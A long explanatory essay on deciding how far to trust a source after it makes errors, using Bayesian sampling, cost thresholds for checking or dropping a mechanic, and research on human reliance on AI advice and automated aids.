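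The second account, by Erik Olsson, lets the listener conclude that a source is worse than random and tends to say the opposite of the truth. This makes sense for a habitual liar, but a listener who wrongly reaches that conclusion will treat each true statement as evidence for its opposite. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* describes some earlier results for Olsson's model as disastrous. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic problem of learning from sources when the listener has to estimate their reliability from their own reports.

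Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated otherwise ideal reasoners and found that, under some conditions, they reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging the quality of their evidence. But Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that two people's beliefs can diverge just because they began with different views of how reliable their sources were, even when neither dismisses evidence for being unwelcome.

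It can seem reasonable to conclude, wrongly, that a source made something up. In 2026, someone researching the nineteenth-century opium trade between the United States and China wanted to know how the trade came to be banned for the second time. Two AI products, Claude's research tool and the online encyclopedia Grokipedia, named the Angell Treaty of 1880. The researcher had read that treaty, which dealt only with immigration. Claude gave no specific source, Grokipedia cited its "internal knowledge", and a web search turned up nothing. The researcher concluded that the AIs had made the claim up.

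The researcher later saw a second treaty mentioned in passing on an auction website. The American envoy, James Angell, had negotiated two treaties with China in 1880. The second banned the opium trade, and its text was in a State Department collection under the heading "Commercial Relations and Judicial Procedure". The AI tools had been right, although they should have said which treaty they meant.

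The researcher had better grounds than most people who overrule a source, having read what seemed to be the relevant document. The missing citations were also a fair reason for suspicion. But the researcher was wrong to treat a failed search as proof that the claim was false, when it showed only that nobody had confirmed it. The agreement between the two programs also deserved some weight, though less than agreement between two historians who had worked separately, because both programs may have learned from the same records.

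The researcher had other stories like this one, including a calculation and a correction to some code, and concluded that people should take an AI's disagreement more seriously than they used to. We can't tell from these stories how much more seriously, because the human was wrong in all of them. A useful record would also include the times when the AI was wrong. To build one, the user needs to check claims without selecting the ones that sound false.

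### Checking a sample

Suppose a consultant gives the manager a report containing 400 factual claims, all stated without hesitation. The manager can't check them all, but she can number them and pick 20 with a random-number generator. She should pick the 20 before she starts checking, find out whether each one is right, and record the right claims as well as the wrong ones. If she gives up on the hard ones or swaps in claims that look suspicious, the sample is no longer random.

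She finds three errors in the 20 claims, or 15%. With a Beta(1,1) prior, 17 correct claims and three errors give a Beta(18,4) posterior. The expected accuracy is 18/22, or 82%, and there is a 95% probability that the true error rate is between about 5% and 36%. The consultant could be about as good as he sounds, or wrong in about a third of his claims. If she checked 100 claims and found 15 errors, the range would narrow to 9–23%.

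The successes matter as much as the errors. If consultants come in the same two kinds as the mechanics, right either 95% or 70% of the time, three errors in 20 are only 1.2 times as likely from a bad consultant as from a good one. They raise the probability that this consultant is bad from 20% to 23%, whereas three errors in ten raised the mechanic's probability of being bad to 86%.

A source that is wrong 14% of the time will still get through 20 checks without an error about one time in 20. If only one claim in 100 is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no errors. The manager can therefore use sampling to estimate how often a source is wrong, but not to rule out a rare and costly mistake. If one number in the report will decide whether she buys ten new vans, she should check it even if it isn't in the sample. She should include that result in her count only if the number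 was also in the sample.

The manager should draw her sample from all of the source's claims, including the ones that are hard to check, and then do the work needed to settle the claims she has drawn. Sampling only the easy claims can make a source look better than it is, because a writer may take more care over a name or a date that any reader could look up than over a forecast or a summary of a long document. It can also make the source look worse than it is, if the hard claims are the ones it specializes in. When an answer isn't available yet, the manager can write the claim down and wait, as Goldman's novice does with the eclipse.

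The checker can be wrong too. If the manager wrongly marks one true claim in 20 as false, a perfect report will appear to contain one error in every 20 claims. She should recheck every apparent error against something other than her own memory, and mark the claim as unresolved if she can't settle it. In the opium case, "unresolved" would have been the right mark after the first search. Leaving six of 20 claims unresolved makes the sample less useful than it looks, but it is more honest than counting all six as errors.

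### From one subject to another

The novelist Michael Crichton thought that newspaper readers who find a source unreliable about one thing are far too slow to doubt the rest. In *Gell-Mann Earworms*, Karnofsky quotes Crichton's description of this habit, which Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. An expert reads an article on his own subject and finds that the journalist has completely misunderstood it, perhaps even reversing cause and effect. He then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if it were more accurate, forgetting what he knows.

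A physicist who finds mistakes in a newspaper's physics article has spot-checked the paper, and it would be a waste to forget the result. But it is a small sample from a single subject. Physics may be unusually hard for journalists, and a physicist will notice slips that wouldn't mislead other readers. The foreign pages may also have a correspondent who has lived in the country for years. How much the mistakes reveal about the foreign pages depends on why they were made. They are weak evidence if the reporter didn't know any physics, but strong evidence if the paper prints whatever people will enjoy reading.

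Karnofsky thinks Crichton exaggerates, but that much of what people read is misleading for reasons that apply to almost any subject. Writers are rarely experts, everybody has biases, and most publications reward enjoyable writing more than accurate writing. He recommends the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia, which is to remember constantly while reading that one can't trust the text. He tries to learn about fewer subjects in more depth, and generally doesn't feel entitled to take offence at someone's words until he has spent at least an hour on the accusation.

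Karnofsky accepts that this approach means regarding himself as deeply ignorant about most of the issues that people around him discuss. He can do that when nothing depends on his opinion, but someone who has to vote on Tuesday or choose a treatment can't research every claim, and needs to know which statements from a flawed source are still good enough to use.

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* offers a way to judge which claims to believe from a source you distrust. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers it in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022). In Alexander's example, someone who distrusts Fox News sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running. Alexander argues that the viewer should believe the report, because even a biased channel has limits. It may choose its stories and slant them, but it won't invent a massacre in a famous stadium,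 since the scandal would do it great harm.

Mowshowitz agrees about the shooting because the report makes a specific physical claim, the truth would come out quickly, an error would badly hurt the channel, and the channel isn't in the habit of telling this kind of lie. The story also goes against the political interests of the channel, which opposes gun control. If there were no footage and the channel had a motive to exaggerate shootings, he would put the probability at about 95%, and would check again if his life depended on it.

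Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about how firmly the limits still hold. Alexander thinks everybody knows where they are. Mowshowitz thinks they have moved a long way, especially during the pandemic, and that a false report about a suspect would be mostly forgotten within weeks. Settling this would take evidence about what happens to news organisations when people catch them out, and neither man's examples are enough. Even so, Mowshowitz expects that in practice the two of them would use nearly the same rules of thumb.

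A source can also mislead people without crossing any of these lines. Mowshowitz discusses a *Washington Post* article which suggested that Abraham Lincoln was a friend of Karl Marx. The article said the two had exchanged letters, but Lincoln's was a form letter. Alexander told Mowshowitz he wasn't sure he would have noticed the problem from the article alone. A spot check of single facts could miss it too, so a sample should include a source's main conclusions as well as its names and dates.

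Bounded distrust also works much better for bias than for incompetence, because a source that slants its claims on purpose has a reason to stay accurate where people can catch it. When errors come from ignorance or carelessness, even a claim that is easy to check can still be wrong. For example, ChatGPT gave the wrong number of e's in "seventeen", which anyone who can spell could check.

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". Taken literally, it requires jurors to reject everything a witness says if any of it is false. The usual objection is that people lie or make mistakes about one matter for reasons unrelated to the next. A witness who lies about where he spent the night, to hide an affair, may still tell the truth about the colour of the car he saw. American courts that still use the maxim generally apply it in a weaker form.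 If a witness deliberately said something false about a matter important to the case, jurors may disregard the rest of the testimony but don't have to.

### Does the cause of the error reach the other claim?

The examples of the newspaper, the television channel and the witness all suggest the same rule. An error should lower trust in another claim to the extent that the cause of the error is likely to affect that claim too. Of the four causes of confident error in the first section, some affect more of a source's claims than others.

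| Why the source was wrong | Which other claims to doubt |
|---|---|
| Its evidence was misleading | Claims that rest on the same evidence |
| It was careless or lacked the knowledge | Claims it made with as little care, or on subjects it knows no better |
| It lied | Claims where a lie would benefit it and exposure is unlikely |
| It had a conflict of interest | Claims that favour the same interest |

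Bias usually pushes in one direction, so a source with a conflict of interest may still be believable when it says something that hurts its own side. Careless errors can go either way, so the listener can't correct for them like this. Charles Smith had more than one of these faults. His lack of forensic training was a reason to doubt his other opinions about suspicious deaths, including those in cases nobody had yet questioned. The inquiry also found that he had misled his superiors, which was a reason to doubt his account of his own work.

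Often the listener doesn't know why a source was wrong, and counting more errors of the same kind won't reveal the cause. Suppose the mechanic has made three errors in ten diagnoses of electrical faults, and the manager wonders whether he is also bad at brake work. Before the errors, she thought there was an 80% chance that he was good at both, a 10% chance that he was bad at electrical work only, and a 10% chance that he was bad at both. Good and bad mechanics have the same respective accuracy rates as in the earlier example.

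The two kinds of bad mechanic are equally likely to make three errors in ten electrical diagnoses, so the errors raise the probability of each kind to 43%. The chance that his next diagnosis is right falls from 90% to 73% for electrical problems and from about 93% to 84% for brakes. She should trust him less about brakes too, but the drop is only about half as large as for electrical problems.

She has to check his brake diagnoses to learn more about how reliable they are. If ten in a row are right, the probability that he is bad at both brakes and electrical work falls to about 3%. The chance that his next brake diagnosis is right rises back to 94%, while for electrical work it is still only 76%. She can then keep sending him the brakes and take electrical faults to somebody else. If she had applied *falsus in uno*, she would have stopped using a good brake mechanic because of his electrical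 mistakes. With Gell-Mann amnesia, she would have kept trusting him with electrical work despite them.

The starting probabilities matter because they reflect how common each kind of fault is. If most bad mechanics are simply careless, the manager should give "bad at both" a higher starting probability, and the electrical errors should then reduce trust in the mechanic's brake work more. In experiments, people's mistrust spreads from one kind of question to another, as a later section describes, but this doesn't show that it spreads by the right amount.

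An interview can sometimes replace several checks. If the mechanic says he has never worked on the new electrical system, and all his errors involve that system, they more likely come from inexperience with it than from general carelessness. The manager shouldn't take his word for it, since a careless mechanic would want her to believe the same thing, but she can check her records to see which vans he got wrong.

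### When a discredited source agrees with you

Agreement from an unreliable source can also be a problem. In *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, Blanchard imagines someone who favours accepting more refugees, hasn't read much about refugee crime in the United States, and has come to believe that refugees commit more crimes than citizens. She then meets a white nationalist who believes the same thing. Blanchard argues that this may give her a reason to doubt her belief. If he is usually wrong about such matters, his agreement is evidence that the belief is false. It may also suggest that she formed the belief in the same bad way he did, such as by generalizing from sensational news stories.

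Blanchard also describes two moral worries. The shared belief might reveal a vice in her that she hadn't noticed, or she might have missed a consequence that makes it attractive to bigots. But he doesn't think bad company always matters. If someone who gets 95% of his sums wrong agrees that 35 + 15 = 50, his agreement may be some evidence against the answer, but the listener's own evidence for it is overwhelming. An expert is in less danger than a layperson because she has more evidence of her own.

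Levy (2020), in *When is company unwelcome*, proposes that the unwelcome people who share a belief should count against it if the belief expresses the trait that makes them unwelcome, as a belief about refugee crime might express racism, or if there is reason to think that an unreliable process produced it. Finding that Osama bin Laden thought the sky was blue clearly shouldn't count against that belief, since his view of the sky had nothing to do with terrorism.

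Piovarchy (2023), in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, replies that such agreement rarely gives anyone a new reason to change their mind. He distinguishes unreliable people, whose answers have little connection with the truth, from anti-reliable people, whose answers tend to be the opposite of the truth. Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get almost every open question wrong but about half of the true-or-false questions right. To score much lower than half, they would have to detect the right answers in order to avoid them.

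Bayes' rule supports the distinction. Suppose a listener is 70% sure of a true-or-false claim, and a source that reached its view independently agrees with her. If the source is right 30% of the time, its agreement should lower her confidence to 50%. If it is right half the time, she should stay at 70%. If it is right 70% of the time, like the bad mechanic, her confidence should rise to 84%, so his agreement is still evidence even though he deserves less trust than he claims.

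A source that is usually wrong can still support a claim when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a van has ten possible faults, all equally likely at the start, and a mechanic names the right one 30% of the time, with his errors spread evenly over the other nine. He then has only about an 8% chance of naming any particular wrong fault. If he names the fault that the manager already suspected, her odds on that fault should rise almost fourfold, even though he is wrong about most vans.

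Piovarchy also argues against doing the opposite of what unreliable people do, because the result depends on how the question is worded. Suppose refugees commit somewhat less crime than other people. If someone asks the white nationalist whether they commit more, he says yes, and a listener who reverses his answer moves closer to the truth. If someone asks whether they commit the same amount, he correctly says no, and reversing that answer moves her further away. His answers would be reliably wrong under both wordings only if his beliefs changed with the question.

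Piovarchy makes a strong case against treating agreement as evidence that a claim is false. His case is weaker against the worry about a shared bad process, which he accepts is sometimes right. For example, someone who believes that none of her friends like her should take seriously that depression often produces that belief, because depression is common among people like her. He thinks the deciding question is whether she has learned that a bad process is more common among people like her than she had thought. She can use Levy's test to find where such a process might be at work, but she still has to ask how likely it is in her own case.

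Agreement from a discredited source is a reason to check where your own view came from. Suppose the manager thinks a van's gearbox is failing and hears that a mechanic she dismissed last year agrees. She shouldn't change her mind because of his reputation, but she should ask how each of them reached that view. If they both got it from the same repair forum, his agreement adds nothing, and she should check the forum's record before she pays for a new gearbox.

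## When is a source no longer worth its cost?

Once the manager has estimated how often her mechanic is right, she can act on his next diagnosis at once, check it first, or ignore it and do what she would have done without him. Her choice should depend on his accuracy, but also on the value of a right answer, the damage from a wrong one, the cost of checking and the quality of her alternative.

### Use it, check it or drop it

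Let p be the chance that the mechanic is right, which the manager can estimate from his track record. A right diagnosis is worth B to the firm, acting on a wrong one loses L, and a reliable check costs c. If she does without him, she sends the van to the dealer, which is worth A after she has paid the dealer's bill. On average, the three options are worth:

- pB − (1 − p)L if she acts on the diagnosis without checking it
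- pB + (1 − p)A − c if she checks it first and goes to the dealer when it is wrong
- A if she goes straight to the dealer

Suppose B is £60, L is £120, A is £20 and c is £10. In pounds, acting on the mechanic's word unchecked is then worth 180p − 120, checking it first is worth 40p + 10, and going to the dealer is worth 20. The manager should therefore drop the mechanic for the dealer if he is right less than 25% of the time, check his word if he is right between 25% and about 93% of the time, and act on it unchecked above that.

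The lower limit is low enough that a mechanic who is usually wrong can still be worth consulting. Suppose he is right about three vans in ten. Ten checks cost £100, and each of the three right diagnoses is worth £40 more than a trip to the dealer, so the firm gains £120 and ends up £20 ahead. The checks stop the manager from acting on the seven wrong diagnoses. For the same reason, an assistant that is often wrong can still be useful for questions whose answers are easy to check.

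In general, the lower limit is c/(B − A) and the upper limit is 1 − c/(L + A). A right answer is worth B − A more than the fallback, and catching a wrong one saves L + A, because she avoids the loss and still gets the value of the fallback.

After three errors in ten diagnoses, the mechanic had a 73% chance of being right next time. With these costs, the manager should keep him and check everything he tells her. She should do the same even if she were certain he was one of the bad mechanics, because they are still right 70% of the time. If he had made no errors, she could stop checking. With one error, he would be almost exactly at the upper limit.

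If a check costs £25, the limits become 62.5% and about 82%, so the manager should drop more mechanics and also act on the word of more of them without checking. A mechanic with two errors in ten, who has an 84% chance of being right next time, no longer gets checked, although he hasn't improved. If a check costs more than about £31, it is never the best option. The only limit left is 78%, where acting on a mechanic's word is worth the same as going to the dealer, so the manager should drop the mechanic with three errors in ten.

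| What changes | Drop below | Use unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (B = £60, L = £120, A = £20, c = £10) | 25% | 93% |
| A check costs £25 | 62.5% | 82% |
| A check costs £35 | 78% | 78% |
| The check catches only half of the errors | 73% | 86% |
| The fallback is worth £40 | 50% | 94% |
| A wrong answer costs £20 | 25% | 75% |
| A wrong answer costs £2,000 | 25% | 99.5% |

There is no single error rate at which to stop relying on a source, because the decision also depends on how much checks and errors cost. A mechanic who is right 76% of the time is no longer worth using if a check costs £35, can work unchecked if his errors cost only £20, and needs checking in the other five cases. Compensation for errors would also affect the decision, because it reduces L, the loss from an error.

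The size of the loss doesn't affect the lower limit as long as the check is reliable, because the manager never acts on a wrong answer. If the check misses half the errors, the lower limit rises from 25% to 73%. Someone who is bad at spotting mistakes therefore needs a much better source than someone who is good at it.

The same source can also deserve different treatment for different claims. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content and deciding whether to accept, verify or discard each item. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. Each simulated reader also has a limited amount of effort, and verifying an item uses some of it. Likewise, before checking a claim, a person with an hour available should consider which other checks she would then have no time for.

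### What else could you be doing?

The opportunity cost of using a source is the value of the fallback. Suppose a rival garage charges the same as the mechanic and is right 95% of the time, so that acting on its diagnoses is worth £51 per van. If the mechanic is right 90% of the time, he is worth £42 per van unchecked, or £46 if the manager checks his diagnoses and sends the vans he gets wrong to the dealer. He makes money for the firm, but she should still leave him because the rival would earn it more. Checking him and sending his failures to the rival wouldn't help, because the check costs £10 and a right diagnosis from him is worth only £9 more than using the rival.

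Attention spent on one task is also unavailable for others. In the experiments in Schuler (2024), *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, people used an automated aid to look for threats while also doing a tracking task. They accepted somewhat lower accuracy in spotting threats so they could give more attention to tracking. This may have been a sensible trade, though it would look careless to someone who saw only their results on threats.

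A source that is less accurate than its user can still be worth using if doing the task without it takes enough effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or do the task herself. If a right answer is worth 1, she should accept when the AI's chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β), where a is her own accuracy, λ is the effort the task takes her and β is the penalty for a mistake, both in the same units as the value of a right answer. If β is 1, someone who never makes mistakes but spends half a unit of effort on each task should accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right.

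If the manager could diagnose vans herself with 90% accuracy, at a cost of £22 in time, her work would be worth £20, the same as the dealer's. If she had no cheap way to check a diagnosis, she should prefer a mechanic who is right 80% of the time to doing the job herself.

### When someone else pays for the errors

So far the manager has borne both the effort of checking and the losses from mistakes, but in many workplaces an employee does the checking and someone else bears most of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In the model, more effort on checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after finding an error.

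In the paper's numerical example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker can't spot the AI's errors, and doing the task takes effort worth 4 units to them. If they hand it over, they lose 1.4 units from lower accuracy but save those 4. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower accuracy and gains only 1.2 from the saved effort. So even though nobody is lazy or mistaken about how good the AI is, the worker should hand over everything, and the employer would have been better off without the AI.

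Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in someone's ability to check can change which option is best for them. The same kind of sudden change happens under the manager's rule. If her mechanic's accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, she should stop checking him, and the number of wrong diagnoses she acts on rises from zero to six in every hundred. She comes out ahead because she saves £1,000 in checks and loses £840 through the errors, but a customer whose brakes were among the six would be worse off.

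*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) describes a medical example in which a decision-maker who would otherwise have ordered a diagnostic test gets advice from an AI and treats the patient without testing. The decision-maker is better off when the saved cost of the test is included, but the value of the decisions themselves falls by about 17.6%. The paper recommends finding out whether an AI's recommendations and confidence flags discourage tests or reviews that could have changed the decision. An employer can also shift some of the loss onto the person who decides whether to check, but this helps only if that person can catch the errors.

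### Confidence shows the user where to check

The rule so far treats all of the mechanic's diagnoses as equally likely to be right. A source that expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong lets the user rely on some of its answers more than others.

Suppose two mechanics each diagnose 100 vans and get ten wrong. One says he is unsure about 25 of them, which include all ten errors. The other sounds certain every time. With the original costs, the manager earns £4,500 by acting on the first mechanic's 75 confident diagnoses. She pays £250 to check the other 25. Fifteen are right and earn her £900, and she earns £200 by sending the remaining ten vans to the dealer. Her total after paying for the checks is £5,350.

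With the mechanic who always sounds certain, she does best to check all 100 diagnoses, which leaves her with £4,600. Checking none would leave £4,200. She ends up £750 worse off than with the mechanic who admits his doubts, because she pays for 75 checks on diagnoses that were correct. To be worth as much to her, the certain mechanic would have to be right more than 96% of the time.

When a check costs £25, the gap widens slightly to £800. The doubtful diagnoses are right only 60% of the time, which is below the new lower limit, so the manager should ignore them and send those 25 vans to the dealer, which leaves her with £5,000. With the mechanic who always sounds certain, checking is now too expensive, so she accepts every diagnosis, pays for all ten errors and ends up with £4,200.

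This only works if the errors tend to be among the doubtful diagnoses. If all ten errors were among the 75 confident diagnoses and the manager checked only the doubtful ones, she would make £3,950, less than if she checked nothing. She needs to test a random sample of the confident diagnoses before she stops checking them.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a less accurate AI can be the better teammate if it makes its errors where the user already knows to take over. They trained AI models to maximize the expected payoff of the human and AI together, and in most of their tests the expected payoff rose while accuracy fell. But expected payoff depends on the AI's own stated probabilities. When they scored the actual decisions, the payoff fell on all four real-world datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The argument is sound, but these experiments don't show that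 training a model this way can yet improve a team's actual decisions.

There is better evidence that misplaced confidence hurts the people who rely on it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles (high for right advice and low for wrong advice), reversed on seven and medium on five.

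Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while miscalibrated advice raised it by 2. Participants tended to follow wrong advice that sounded confident and reject correct advice that didn't. Rejecting correct advice was probably the bigger problem here, because people working alone in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so wrong advice had few chances to replace a correct answer. Confident errors should do more damage among people who usually get the answer right by themselves.

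Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and each kind of advice always came with the same puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues also compared a helpful signal with a misleading one, whereas a source that always sounds certain gives no signal. Participants rated advice as more useful when it sounded confident (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Calibration made a much smaller difference (2.21 versus 2.09), so asking users how useful a source is won't reliably show whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

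### Using disagreement when confidence is no help

If a source always sounds certain, the user can still look for doubtful answers by comparing its answers with someone else's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way to do this. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

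Berger and colleagues calculated how this approach would have performed on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, fake videos and hotel reviews. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person see the AI's advice and make the final decision. The AI was right 77% of the time, but people mostly kept their first answers when it contradicted them. They adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

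The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The method still helped overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The method would work less well with a source that was usually wrong. It also did badly on the hotel reviews, where people trying to spot fakes were right only 51% of the time and so were little help in settling disagreements.

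The extra accuracy takes more work. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, and the first person has to judge every case without help. The person and the AI can also agree because they made the same mistake. Still, it might be worthwhile for the manager to ask each driver what he thinks is wrong before the mechanic looks at the van, and to check only the diagnoses that surprise the driver.

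### Is 70% a general limit?

Researchers have tried to find the accuracy below which an alarm or other diagnostic aid is worse than none. The best-known estimate, about 70%, comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, describes Wickens and Dixon's method. They collected 16 studies with 35 comparisons between people who had an imperfect aid and people who had none. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened performance, and zero otherwise. A line fitted through these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

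Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter criteria for including studies, and measured the size of each effect instead of just whether it was significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65% from 12 studies, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. The aid's reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, which used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

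Individual results vary a lot. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance on an artificial visual search. In a flight task, an aid that was right 60% of the time and gave many false alarms made students much worse at another task they were doing. When an equally accurate aid missed events instead of raising false alarms, one measure of performance fell and another rose, but neither change was significant.

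Even the accuracy figure can depend on which cases are counted, and a source can look reliable if it gets credit for questions that nobody would have got wrong. The aviation researchers wanted to know whether to put warnings from a program called Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other, on air traffic controllers' radar screens. When they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the program had correctly ignored, its accuracy was above the top of their interval. When they left all of those pairs out, its accuracy was below the bottom.

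In a later experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. This fits the general pattern but doesn't establish the limit below which an aid stops helping. People gave the aids too little weight, which reduced their performance a lot with the good aids and very little with the poor one.

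People can ignore a bad aid, so it makes them less accurate only when they give its evidence the wrong weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person who gave an AI's evidence exactly the right weight would never be less accurate with it than without it. A doctor gives it the wrong weight if, for example, the doctor and the AI both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray and the doctor treats the AI's agreement as a second opinion.

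*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who ignore the overlap between an AI's evidence and what they already know. Even a weak AI helps them if less than half of its evidence repeats what they know, but a weak AI makes them less accurate if more than half does. Two aids that are both right 65% of the time can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what their users already know.

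People may rely too little on a strong source. Kong and colleagues analysed how 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models released in 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The stronger model, GPT-4o, would have done better alone than it did with a person making the final choice. Kong and colleagues conclude that an organisation should hide a weak AI's advice, show people a middling one's advice and let a strong one decide. These choices resemble the manager's three options, but the boundaries between them depend on the overlap and on how people use the advice, as well as on accuracy.

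The 70% figure is a reasonable basis for suspecting an alarm, especially when the person using it is busy with something else. It shouldn't be used to decide whether to keep a mechanic, a newspaper or a chatbot. Most of the studies behind it measured performance on a fixed task, without accounting for the time or money a check would have taken or what else the person could have used.

### When to stop reading

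A reader who finds a blatant mistake in a book has to decide whether to keep reading. A sensible rule is to stop when the insight she expects from another hour of reading is worth less to her than what else she could do with the hour. She should therefore stop sooner if she has a long list of other things to read. The mistake matters because it lowers how much she expects to learn from the rest of the book, but a book with some bad errors can still be the best one available.

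Suppose a reader gets four new ideas an hour from a history book. After finding several confident errors, she starts checking each idea, which takes ten minutes, and finds that a quarter of them are false. She now gets three sound ideas every 100 minutes, or 1.8 an hour, and most of the drop from four comes from the time spent checking. If the next book on her pile would give her two ideas an hour that she didn't need to check, she should switch, even though the history book looked twice as good before she found the errors.

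A reader is less likely to notice bad arguments for things she already believes, so it makes sense to penalize those more heavily when she does notice them. A book's worth also depends on what she wants from it. A memoir by a general who is wrong about why he lost can still be the best record of what he was thinking.

If a reader finds a book's errors after 300 of its 400 pages, her decision to continue should depend only on what she would get from the last 100 pages and what else she could read in that time. Stopping can feel wasteful, but she can't get back the hours she has spent whether she finishes or not. She might reasonably finish if the final chapter brings the argument together, because that chapter is part of what she has left to read.

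If the manager paid the mechanic £600 in January for a year of diagnoses, that money is gone whether or not she keeps using him, so it isn't a reason to keep acting on bad advice. But the prepayment does make his next diagnosis free, while a rival would charge for one, and she should count that difference because it is a future cost. His years with the firm also matter if they have taught her how often he is right or how to check his work easily.

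Switching can also have a cost. Suppose finding and trying the rival garage would take £200 of her time. The mechanic who is right 73% of the time is worth about £39 a van if she checks his work, and the rival is worth £51, so switching pays for itself after 17 vans. Switching is worth the £200 if she will be running the fleet for years, but if she plans to sell it next month, she should stay with the mechanic and keep checking his work.

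## Should reliance be cut at once or by degrees, and when should a source be tried again?

The manager has several options between acting on everything the mechanic says and never calling him again. She can check more of his diagnoses, stop sending him one kind of fault, treat his opinion as one of several, or use him only for ideas about where to look. The best choice depends mostly on which kinds of fault he gets wrong and how easily she can catch his errors.

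Checking a source's answers more makes sense when the source is still right fairly often and its errors are easy to catch. It is also the easiest step to reverse, because every check adds to the source's track record. Dropping the source for one subject works when the errors cluster there, as with the mechanic who was bad at electrical faults but good at brakes. But the manager then has to know what kind of fault a van has before she decides whom to ask, and she may not know that if the van just won't start.

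Giving a source less weight makes sense when several sources answer the same question and it is easy to ask them all. Using a source only for leads means believing its suggestions only after confirming them elsewhere. This suits a source that is usually wrong but whose bad leads are quick to rule out. The researcher looking for the opium treaty got the decisive lead from an auction website, which is not an authority on diplomatic history. But a lead can narrow the search too much. A manager who has been told the gearbox is at fault may stop looking once she finds something slightly wrong with it.

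Stopping altogether is best when even limited use isn't worth the trouble, or when errors are disastrous and hard to catch. It is also the safest response to a liar, who can learn which claims get checked and lie about the others.

### Halving a source's weight at each error

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives a rule for reducing a source's weight by degrees on questions with two possible answers. In the version taught in *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013), every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the user adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. When she learns the correct answer, she halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

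Suppose the manager asks the mechanic, the dealer and a diagnostic app whether each van will pass its annual inspection. The table shows each source's forecast, with its weight at the time in brackets.

| Van | Mechanic | Dealer | App | Weighted vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass (1) | fail (1) | pass (1) | pass, 2 to 1 | fail |
| 2 | pass (0.5) | pass (1) | fail (0.5) | pass, 1.5 to 0.5 | pass |
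| 3 | pass (0.5) | fail (1) | pass (0.25) | fail, 1 to 0.75 | fail |
| 4 | pass (0.25) | fail (1) | pass (0.125) | fail, 1 to 0.375 | pass |
| 5 | fail (0.25) | pass (0.5) | fail (0.125) | pass, 0.5 to 0.375 | pass |

By the third van, the dealer's vote outweighs the other two combined. The dealer is wrong about the fourth van and loses half of that voting weight, but still has a vote and is right again about the fifth. The weighted vote makes two mistakes, compared with three for a simple majority and one for the dealer.

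If the best of n sources makes m errors, the weighted vote makes at most about 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. This follows from bounding the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the weight supported the wrong answer, so halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of the best source. Therefore (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, and taking logarithms gives the bound, because 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

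If the best of the manager's three sources is wrong on five of 100 vans, her vote will be wrong on at most 15, even though she didn't know at the start which source was best. This holds for any sequence of vans and any pattern of errors.

The bound limits her errors only relative to those of her best source, so she may make many errors if all her sources do. Once the best source is wrong about one time in five, the bound guarantees no better accuracy than tossing a coin. The rule also doesn't account for how sure each source was or how much harm each mistake did.

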